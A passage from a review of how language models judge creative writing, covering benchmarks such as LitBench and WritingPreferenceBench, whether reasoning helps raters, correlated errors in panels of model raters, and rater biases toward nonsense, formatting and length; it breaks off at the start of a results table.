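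The untrained raters, meaning ordinary models used without any extra training, also had to explain before choosing. Some of the results were:

| Rater | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 70.0% |
| o4-mini, untrained reasoning model | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained reasoning model | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73.1% |
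| Trained to score each story | 78% |
| Trained to choose immediately | 78% |
| Trained to explain, then choose | 72% |

The reasoning models had no clear advantage. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by one point, which is about the standard error of a single result on this many pairs. But V3 also had to explain its choice, so the comparison only shows that reasoning adds little for a model that already writes an explanation.

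Fein and colleagues trained models on the same pairs with and without explanations, so comparing these models shows the effect of explaining more clearly. Explaining before choosing lowered accuracy by six points, though the loss was smaller in larger models. The best models that explained first reached 74 percent accuracy. Models that chose immediately did about as well at 1 billion parameters as at larger sizes.

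The researchers suggest that explanations add noise when raters judge literary quality. To find out why, they measured features of the untrained raters' explanations and checked which ones predicted correct verdicts. Discussing the plot was the best predictor, with 14.8 percent higher accuracy, and most other features had almost no relation to accuracy. This doesn't explain much, because raters may discuss the plot more when one story's plot is obviously better, which would also make the choice easier. The explanations also came from the untrained raters, so they can't show what went wrong in the trained model.

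The choice of teacher offers a simpler explanation. GPT-4.1 agreed with the voters 70.2 percent of the time, and the model trained to imitate its explanations agreed with them 72 percent of the time. That model probably also learned GPT-4.1's criteria, which predict the votes less well than what it could have learned from the votes themselves.

### What upvotes measure

A rater that predicts upvotes well may have learned what makes a story good, or only what is popular on one forum. Fein and colleagues list humour, social dynamics, the time of posting and the author's reputation among the things that can affect votes. Their 2025 version of *LitBench* adds that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Some of the researchers' prompts for the untrained raters also asked which story would get more upvotes, which may not be the better story.

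To find out what voters prefer, the researchers trained a small network to describe each pair with 32 features, then predicted the winner from those features alone. The predictions were right 61.2 percent of the time. Voters favoured characters' inner thoughts, witty or darkly comic dialogue, and stories that refer to themselves as stories. Sustained first-person narration was the strongest feature, and it counted against a story, as did long passages of world-building.

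Fein and colleagues take these features as evidence that the votes reflect writing quality, since the features are recognisably literary. I agree that they are literary, but first-person narration isn't a flaw, and a rater trained on these votes may learn to treat it as one.

A follow-up with new readers gave modest support. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained scoring model picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 crowdworkers compared the two, they chose the one the model had rated best 56.4 percent of the time. That is better than chance, but the difference should have been easiest to see here, because the model had picked the extremes of a large set. Stories by the same two models may be too alike for readers to agree on. The 2025 version reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance in this test, so the trained model still did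 better.

The best trained model often did no better than chance at predicting human judgements from outside LitBench. It was right on 68 of 144 comparisons drawn from *Art or Artifice?*, a collection of New Yorker fiction and early model writing, and on 578 of 1,210 pairs of edited drafts. It did better on a set of 301 style imitations, with 66.8 percent accuracy. Its 78 percent on LitBench therefore mostly measures how well it predicts votes on r/WritingPrompts.

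### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, which ByteDance and the research community M-A-P built to test taste when raters can't rely on obvious mistakes to choose between responses. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15 percent for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. The benchmark contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses.

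A pair needed a gap of at least one point, and at least two of three annotators had to agree on which response was better. Three annotators who all have a preference always produce a majority, so the agreement rule can exclude a pair only when at least one of them has no preference.

The pairs are also less well matched for length than the description suggests. In English, the standard deviation of length is 1,802 for the preferred responses and 593 for the rejected ones. The standard deviation of the length difference within pairs must therefore be at least 1,802 − 593 = 1,209, about twice that of the rejected responses' lengths. This means many pairs must contain texts of quite different lengths.

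The table shows what percentage of the time each rater chose the response that the annotators preferred. The averages come from the published results for each model.

| Rater | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 14 untrained raters, average | 55.5 | 52.0 |
| 4 ordinary reward models, average | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, the best of those four | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8 | 50.3 |
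| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| 3 RM-R1 models, average | 67.0 | 62.1 |

The RM-R1 models are reward models that reason before choosing. One of the three reached 81.8 percent accuracy on the English pairs, but the other two did no better in English than RM-Mistral-7B, which outputs a score without reasoning. The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* reports the 81.8 percent as the accuracy of reasoning reward models in general, compares it with 53.9 percent for untrained raters over both languages, and concludes that judging taste may require reasoning.

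Among the untrained raters, the study found a correlation of only 0.08 between reasoning ability and accuracy. In English, Claude 4 Opus with thinking reached 61.0 percent accuracy and OpenAI's o3 reached 48.1, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which is not a reasoning model, reached 68.7. This fits the LitBench result but is weaker evidence, because the study lists DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, both reasoning models, among its standard models and never compares one model with and without thinking.

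Accuracy also varied widely around the 53.9 percent average depending on the kind of writing, so a rater's overall score on this benchmark is a poor guide to how it will do on stories. The benchmark covers meeting minutes, slogans and product manuals as well as stories. On Chinese fiction, the 14 untrained raters averaged 65.7 percent, and all scored above 50. On Chinese promotional writing, they averaged 37.5 percent, and all scored below 50. Guessing would give a score close to 50 percent, so the raters must have consistently preferred advertisements and speeches that the annotators disliked. The average on English fiction was closer to chance, at 53.2 percent, though Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 71.0.

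### Doubts about the 81.8 percent

The highest score in the table, from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, is probably a mistake. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports its own results for two of the RM-R1 models on the English pairs. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B scored 57.4 percent, close to the original 56.8, but RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.8 percent, 22 points below the original. Different settings could explain some of this gap, but it would be odd for them to affect one model so much and the other hardly at all.

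The original figure for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on English scripts, 85.9 percent, is also inconsistent with the other results. The accuracy of each of the other six reward models corresponds to a whole number of correct choices out of 23, but 85.9 percent does not, since 19 correct choices make 82.6 percent and 20 make 87.0. An average over several runs could produce it, but the study doesn't mention one.

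Other entries are also questionable. The English results for AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general one, are identical in seven of eight categories and differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models would almost never produce this, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Both rows still appear in the January 2026 version. That version also gives the best Chinese result for a reasoning reward model as 64.5 percent in the text but 73.3 percent in the table.

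The three RM-R1 models average 59.7 percent in English when 81.8 is replaced with 59.8. That is still above the average for the ordinary reward models, but below RM-Mistral-7B and well below the best untrained rater.

### StoryRMB and StoryReward

A third benchmark, StoryRMB, contains only fiction. It comes from *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and has 1,133 premises, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. Most of the stories came from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and Qwen-Long, and about 250 premises also had a story by a person. The rater has to pick the preferred story from the four, so guessing is right 25 percent of the time.

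GPT-4o scored highest among the existing raters, at 66.3 percent. Grok 3 scored 62.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.8 percent. Most existing reward models did badly, and several scored below 25 percent.

Xia and colleagues call 66.3 percent far too low for practical use, but picking one story from four is harder than picking one from two. The Bradley–Terry formula allows a rough conversion. Give each rejected story a strength of 1 and the preferred story a strength of s. Then

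P(best of four) = s / (s + 3)

P(better of two) = s / (s + 1)

An accuracy of 0.663 in choosing among four options gives s = 5.9, equivalent to about 86 percent accuracy on pairs. By this measure, GPT-4o did better here than any rater did on LitBench.

The labels probably made the task easier for language models. Four other models ranked the stories first, and people then checked the rankings. People ranked the stories themselves only when the four models strongly disagreed. Someone who checks a ranking is likely to accept it if it looks reasonable, so the labels may be biased towards stories that models rank highly.

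The researchers then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. Training raised the score of the Qwen3-8B version from 53.5 to 75.0 percent and that of the Llama-3.1-8B version from 24.3 to 61.4 percent, though the latter was still below GPT-4o.

In a more practical test, Llama-3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and human annotators ranked them. The story that StoryReward-Qwen rated highest ranked above those chosen by five other reward models in 68 to 75 percent of cases, and below them in 14 to 26 percent. This is useful evidence because people did the ranking, but the five other models had scored between 15 and 50 percent on StoryRMB, and GPT-4o wasn't among them.

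StoryReward also did better than existing raters when a person had written the preferred story, which the researchers see as closer alignment with human taste. However, about 30,000 of its training pairs set a person's story against a version that a language model had deliberately made worse, on the assumption that the original was better. StoryReward may have learned to recognise and prefer human prose. A rater that did only that would choose correctly every time in this part of the test, because the human story is always the right answer.

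### Why the benchmarks disagree about reasoning

LitBench suggests that reasoning hurts a trained rater, but WritingPreferenceBench suggests that it helps a great deal. Much of the conflict disappears if the 81.8 percent figure is wrong. The remaining conflict may come from differences in how the models learned to reason and in what the researchers compared.

On LitBench, the model was trained to imitate another model's explanations. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own analyses and is rewarded for those that end in the right verdict. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, used the two methods in turn. The team started with over 4,000 pairs of story continuations that professional screenwriters had compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair, and the team kept the roughly 1,400 whose verdict matched the screenwriters'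 with the continuations in either order. Their largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, was first trained to imitate these analyses, then trained by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on others that several language models had labelled unanimously.

On 500 new pairs, the model agreed with screenwriters 63.1 percent of the time after training to imitate its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 68.3 percent after reinforcement learning. The two smaller models gained 6.3 and 4.9 points from reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself agreed with the screenwriters 60.0 percent of the time, so the finished model did more than reproduce its teacher's judgments.

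A model of the same size that only output a score did worse, at 54.1 percent, whereas in LitBench the models that only output a score did better. The amount of data may explain the difference, though no one has tested this directly. LitBench's scoring models were trained on almost 44,000 pairs with human votes, about ten times as many as the screenwriters had compared. A model trained only on labels may need that many to learn what readers like, while a model that writes an analysis can use what it learned about stories in earlier training.

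Rewarding correct verdicts has a weakness of its own. With only two possible answers, a bad analysis still leads to the right one about half the time, and training then reinforces it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to prevent this by also rewarding analyses that covered the points a human critic would make. They trained Gemma3-12B on a mixture of general preference data and LitBench's training pairs, and tested it on LitBench and on WQ-Arena, another benchmark of writing quality:

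| Training | LitBench | WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Imitating human critiques | 63.8% | 61.5% |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Reward for correct verdicts and good critiques | 69.6% | 65.2% |

Training a model to imitate critiques again lowered its accuracy on LitBench. This time people had written the critiques, but about general requests instead of stories. Rewarding only correct verdicts made almost no difference on LitBench. Rewarding good critiques as well improved results on both benchmarks, but on LitBench the result was only 0.3 points above that of DPO, a simpler method that learns directly from preferences.

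The comparison in *Beyond Correctness* doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because its reward models also differ in other ways, such as their training data. One of the four ordinary models was built for mathematics, so its failure on poetry is weak evidence about whether reasoning would have helped. *EnGRICH* also reports LitBench results for two existing reward models of similar size. That comparison has the same problem, but the model without reasoning did better. The reasoning model RM-R1-14B reached 65.1 percent, and UltraRM-13B, which only outputs a score, reached 69.8 percent.

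The two benchmarks also differ in who wrote the texts. People wrote LitBench's stories, while language models, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote everything in WritingPreferenceBench. The rater in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* nearly always preferred reasoning models' stories, although readers did not. Such a preference would lower a rater's accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench but not on LitBench. Length may also matter. In *RMGAP* (2026), another benchmark for reward models, one generative model was less accurate on writing than on reasoning tasks (62.4 versus 65.7 percent), while a leading scoring model was more accurate on writing (67.7 versus 65.9 percent). The writing samples were the longest texts in that benchmark, and *RMGAP* suggests that differences in formatting and phrasing may have distracted the generative models.

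To settle the question for fiction, researchers would need to train two copies of the same base model on LitBench's pairs, one to output a score and the other to reason, using reinforcement learning. They would then need to test both against the preferences of readers from outside Reddit. The test is simpler for untrained raters, since many current models let the user switch thinking on or off and LitBench's pairs are public.

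## Panels of raters and the errors they share

No single rater in the studies of fiction agreed with readers closely enough to be trusted alone. One remedy is a panel, which combines the scores or votes of several raters in the hope that their mistakes cancel out, as independent mistakes tend to do. But language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies, so a large panel may be little better than two independent raters.

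### The case for panels

The mathematical argument dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose three raters are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Then

P(all three right) = 0.7³ = 0.343

P(exactly two right) = 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441

If three raters are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With nine such raters the figure is about 90 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the panel grows.

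Condorcet's theorem assumes that the question has a right answer, that each rater is right more than half the time, and that the raters' mistakes are independent. If three independent raters are each right only 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 35 percent of the time. Some raters of fiction may be no better than chance on some qualities. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, Llama's scores for human stories did not correlate significantly with readers' scores on four of the 11 dimensions.

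Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, made the practical case. Their panel consisted of three small models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared it with GPT-4, the usual choice of rater at the time. In one task, the raters checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer. In another, they compared chatbot replies, and the researchers checked the resulting ranking of models against Chatbot Arena's. The table gives kappa with human annotators for three sets of questions, and Kendall's tau for the ranking:

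| Rater | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every measure and cost seven to eight times less. It also treated the models it rated more evenly than its individual members did. On harder questions that needed several searches, the gap between the accuracy a rater gave a model and the accuracy people gave it had a standard deviation across models of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 points for GPT-3.5.

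GPT-4's weak results were partly due to its prompt. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5. The gap between the panel and GPT-4 in the chatbot ranking is also small. The published correlations are consistent with a ranking of nine models, which has 36 pairs, so the panel probably ordered 32 pairs correctly, compared with 30 for GPT-4.

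In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) used a panel for a more subjective task. Twenty models wrote 100 dilemmas about conflicts between people, and each model replied to all of them. All 20 then compared every reply with one from a fixed reference model. Separately, 102 people compared replies from nine of the models.

The council's ranking of those nine models had a Spearman's correlation of 0.92 with people's ranking. One member, DBRX, reached 0.917 alone. It probably matched the council exactly, because with nine models and no ties the nearest possible values are 0.900 and 0.933, so the council's 0.92 is probably 0.917 rounded. But DBRX would have been hard to pick in advance, since its own replies ranked only tenth out of 20. A panel protects against choosing a bad rater, even if it doesn't beat the best one. It also reduces the effect of self-preference.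 Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the council did, but leaving out the self-ratings barely changed the ranking.

Agreement on individual replies was much lower, at 51.9 percent between two people and 54.2 percent between people and the council's majority. These figures are little better than chance if they are raw percentages, but Zhao and colleagues define agreement as kappa elsewhere.

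### How shared errors limit a panel

Suppose k raters score a story, each with an error of variance v, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. The variance of their average contains k terms for the single raters and k × (k − 1) terms for the pairs:

variance of the average = (k × v + k × (k − 1) × r × v) / k² = v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Let v be the variance of each rater's error and r the correlation between any two raters' errors. Averaging nine raters reduces the variance to v/9 if r is 0 but leaves it at v if r is 1. For values of r in between, the variance approaches r × v as the panel grows, because averaging doesn't remove the error the raters share.

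Dividing v by this variance gives the effective number of raters, which is how many independent raters would produce an equally precise average:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine raters with a correlation of r = 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 independent raters. Five are equivalent to 1.95 and a hundred to 2.52. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1 / r, or about 2.6, so no panel with that correlation can match three independent raters.

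The formula treats all raters as equally noisy and equally correlated. It also describes averages, so it is only a guide to how often a majority will be right.

Ignoring the correlation between raters' errors makes a ranking look more certain than it is. When Zhao and colleagues counted every vote separately, they could tell the two models apart in 90.5 percent of pairs, meaning their confidence intervals didn't overlap. When they reduced each comparison to one majority verdict, the figure fell to 73.7 percent, the same as for Mistral Large alone. Some of the drop occurred because a majority verdict discards how close the vote was. But some of the apparent certainty probably came from treating 20 correlated votes as independent evidence.

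### Nine models, about two votes

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a rater reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations for an event. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The panel also rated 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench.

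| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of raters | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single rater | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

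The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand, and an arbitrary rule settled 11 tied votes. For the last row, Kohli simulated raters that made each model's usual mistakes on items of similar difficulty, but independently of one another. Such a panel would have been 22 points more accurate than the real one on MNLI.

Unanimous votes were much less reliable than they would have been if the raters' errors were independent. On MNLI, all nine raters gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those labels were wrong. With independent errors, about 0.02 percent of unanimous labels would have been wrong.

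Ambiguous items may explain some of this, but they can't explain all of it. All nine raters were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. On average, 35 percent of the human annotators had given the panel's supposedly wrong answer. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine raters were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item, and these were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between people's errors, much lower than the correlation between the models' errors.

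More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried giving accurate raters more weight, and also tried Dawid–Skene, which estimates each rater's typical mistakes from how the raters' votes overlap. The best result from these two methods closed 10.5 percent of the gap between the majority vote's actual and predicted accuracy. A third method, which chose weights to cancel the shared errors, closed 20.6 percent of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7 to 86.2 percent.

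Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the labels made almost no difference to the correlation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2 percent. Kohli attributes this to models that reason in similar ways reinforcing the same errors. If so, having every member of a panel explain before scoring could make the panel less diverse.

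These results seem to contradict Verga and colleagues mainly because the two studies make different comparisons. In their headline result, Verga and colleagues compare their panel with GPT-4, which wasn't a member, while Kohli compares a panel with its best member. Members of Kohli's panel were right on an average of 67.5 percent of the MNLI items, so the panel beat that average by 4.5 points.

The 2024 study's tables list every member of its panel, so Kohli isn't quite right to say that it compared the panel with the average rater. The panel beat its best member by 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and lost to Haiku by 0.006 on HotpotQA. In both studies, a panel mostly did about as well as its best member or worse. The clearest exception is the chatbot ranking, where the panel's lead amounts to about one pair of models.

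Choosing the best panel member requires labelled examples, and the best rater on one task may not be the best on another. Qwen3-32B came first on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI and RewardBench. A researcher without labels may still prefer using a panel to guessing which rater is best.

Kohli's tasks were inference and preference, not fiction, so the figure of two votes may not apply to panels that rate stories. Kohli expects that correlations could differ for open-ended writing. They could be lower if models score literary styles differently, or higher if they all give high scores to the same polished prose.

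### Different developers, similar mistakes

In Kohli's data, choosing models from different companies, the usual way to make a panel diverse, helped very little. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, less than the average of 2.09 for panels of seven.

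Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some agreement above 33 percent is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably choose the same ones. But one pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, so a panel containing both would in effect count one vote twice.

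More accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer, so panels of leading models are likely to share more errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (September 2026), Li, Yu and Li repeated Kohli's test with 32 mostly recent models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. By Kohli's measure, the 32 raters together were worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI.

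Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues used one model as the rater, with its answers as the answer key for the others. The rater accepted wrong answers that matched its own, which overstated the accuracy of weaker models, and rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong, which understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

Errors may be even more correlated when models score on a scale. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65, which would limit any panel to about 1.5 effective raters. However, each model's error is its rating minus the same human rating. If the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model appears too generous, which inflates the correlation.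 The same would happen in a study of fiction with only two or three human readers per story.

Choosing panel members for their differences works better than adding more members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate raters and replaced at most two with raters that ranked between 15th and 32nd. The best swaps raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and the new panels' votes matched the distribution of human labels more closely. The gains may be smaller on new material, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items. Finding these swaps also requires human labels.

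### How many human labels a rater can replace

Another approach is to correct a rater's scores using a small sample of human ones. Suppose a rater approves 80 percent of a model's 10,000 answers. People check 200 of these answers and approve 75 percent, while the rater approves 82 percent of the same 200. The rater is about 7 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 73 percent. In general,

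estimate = average rater score on all answers + average of (human score − rater score) on the labelled answers

The correction removes the rater's average bias, including any bias that a whole panel shares. But it is only as precise as the small human sample allows. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labelling the rater can save. Even with unlimited free ratings and the best possible weighting, the human labels are worth at most

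1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their actual number, where ρ is the correlation between the rater's scores and people's on single answers. A correlation of 0.5 makes 200 labels worth 267, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth about 1,050.

Their main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the rater agrees with people no more often than the model under test succeeds. In that case, the rater can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

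Suppose a model gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and a rater agrees with people on 90 of the 100. The rater then makes 10 mistakes, as many as the model it is checking. If it rejects all 10 bad answers and also 10 good ones, ρ² is 0.44 and the labels are worth 1.8 times their number. If it misses five bad answers and rejects five good ones, ρ² is 0.20 and the factor is only 1.25.

The theorem assumes that human scores have only two values, such as good and bad, and that researchers choose at random which answers to label. It also assumes that the rater agrees with people at least half the time, and that the method gives an unbiased estimate without modelling how scores depend on the question. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to raters that give scores between 0 and 1, but only for the kind of correction described above.

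The most important assumption is that the rater is no better at judging than the model is at the task. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a strong rater checks a weak model. If the rater makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. The measured savings were usually below the theorem's limit. With GPT-4 as the rater on MT-Bench, the savings factor stayed below two for every model. On multiple-choice questions, it exceeded two only when leading models rated much weaker ones or, by a small margin, when the rater gave probabilities instead of verdicts.

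The formula with ρ also gives a rough estimate for fiction. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often readers prefer one model's stories to another's, and the true figure is close to half. If a rater errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice its agreement rate minus one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with voters on 73.1 percent of LitBench's pairs, so ρ would be 0.46 and the factor 1.27. Adding unlimited verdicts from such a rater would therefore help as much as collecting about 27 percent more votes from readers. To halve the number of votes needed, a rater would have to agree with readers about 85 percent of the time.

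A panel can replace the single rater in all these calculations, because the results hold for any substitute for a human score. It saves more human labels than a single rater only if its combined score correlates more strongly with human scores.

### What counts as an error when readers disagree

Kohli counted a rater's choice as an error when it differed from the most common human label. A rater is therefore counted as wrong even if it picks a story that 49 of 100 readers preferred. If nine raters all pick that story, they appear to share an error when they may just have similar tastes. Such close splits are probably common in fiction, since readers in the psychological depth study agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

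Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the panel's votes with the full distribution of human labels. They asked how many randomly drawn human labels would match that distribution as closely as the panel did. Suppose 60 percent of readers prefer story A and 40 percent prefer story B. The squared error of one randomly chosen reader's vote is, on average,

1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48

If 60% of readers prefer A and a panel votes unanimously for A, the panel's squared error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. One reader's vote has an expected squared error of 0.48, so the panel's 32 votes are as accurate as the votes of 0.48 / 0.32 = 1.5 readers. If the panel splits 70 to 30, its squared error is only 0.02 and it is as accurate as 24 readers. By this standard, a panel should disagree about as much as readers do.

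With errors averaged over all the items, the 32 raters were equivalent to 2.3 human labels on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A different panel of 32, which judged whether online comments were toxic, was equivalent to only 1.5. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so this may be the closest of these tasks to judging fiction. More raters of the same kind would add very little, since the first three panels had already reached at least 94 percent of their estimated limits.

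High agreement within a panel doesn't show that its scores are accurate, because the raters may share a bias. Suppose 30 percent of the variation in each rater's scores for a set of stories reflects what readers like, another 30 percent reflects a taste for ornate prose that all the raters share but readers don't, and the remaining 40 percent is each rater's own noise. Any two raters' scores then have a correlation of 0.6, and the average of nine raters has a reliability of 0.93. A researcher who saw only the scores would conclude that the panel was excellent, but the correlation between its average score and what readers like would be 0.68, compared with 0.55 for a single rater. Adding more raters could not raise it above 0.71.

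The raters' scores alone cannot separate shared taste from real quality, and trust-weighted rankings such as EigenBench have the same limitation. Only human readers can show how much of a panel's agreement reflects quality, and they need to check some unanimous verdicts as well as close ones.

Disagreement among the raters can still help identify items the majority may have wrong. On MNLI, the majority was right on 90.9 percent of the unanimous items but only 63.1 percent of the others, and the raters tended to split on items where people split too. A researcher with a small budget for human readers could therefore send them most of the stories that divide the panel and a random sample of the rest.

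## Effects of wording, length and order, and the corrections tested

Scores alone can't reveal a preference that all the raters share, so researchers change the text and check how the ratings respond. Reformatting an answer or showing it second instead of first doesn't change its quality, so its rating should stay the same. Turning a passage into nonsense should lower its rating. These experiments have found large effects for some changes and very small ones for others. Several of the corrections researchers have tested help on one benchmark and do harm on another.

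### Literary nonsense

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP story from March 2026, reports that Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether OpenAI's models can tell literary prose from gibberish. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words related to the body, film noir or technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. The most extreme versions meant almost nothing, including one that began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void".

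The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models evaluated the argument, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The Star doesn't report the scores, so it's unclear how much higher the models rated the nonsense.

Heilig's explanation goes beyond what these measurements show. After a similar experiment in August 2025, he suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to produce text that other language models rate highly, whether or not people find it coherent. This could happen, because if a rater gives an extra point for dense imagery, a model trained on its scores will write more of it, and may later pass the habit on when it rates other models' writing. Liu and colleagues had a similar worry about G-Eval in 2023.

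But a rater's preference for nonsense could have come from human writing, where obscure words often go with literary ambition, or from human voters who like elaborate prose, as the non-experts in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues did. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on human preferences and another on model ratings, then compare what the copies write and which texts they rate highly.

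Heilig also warns that such effects could pass from one version of a model to the next, and says he saw this in his tests. The preference did last from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but these models come from the same developer and probably share much of their training data, which could also explain it.

After publishing the 2025 experiment, Heilig noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had taught the chatbot to recognise them. But the phrases were public by then, so they may have been in the model's training data. Either way, anyone repeating the experiment should write new phrases.

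Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, told AFP it wasn't clear to him that people are so different. Human scores for the same sentences would help show whether they are. The three plain sentences are also a weak comparison, since hardly anyone would call them literary, and a reader might take the nonsense for experimental poetry. Scoring the nonsense above a vivid version that still made sense would be a more serious fault. Heilig's gradual series is well suited to testing for this, because a good rater's scores should rise as the prose gets richer and then fall as the meaning disappears.

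### Formatting and length

Most surface changes are less dramatic. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured several of them in five raters from 2024 and 2025, using pairs of answers that were supposed to be equally good. For formatting, each pair had the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score is

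bias = P(rater chooses the markdown version) − P(rater chooses the plain version)

A rater that chose markdown in 80 of 100 comparisons, plain prose in 10, and called the other 10 ties would score 0.70. The length score works the same way, with the longer answer in place of the markdown one. The results were:

| Rater | Markdown, all topics | Markdown, creative writing | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
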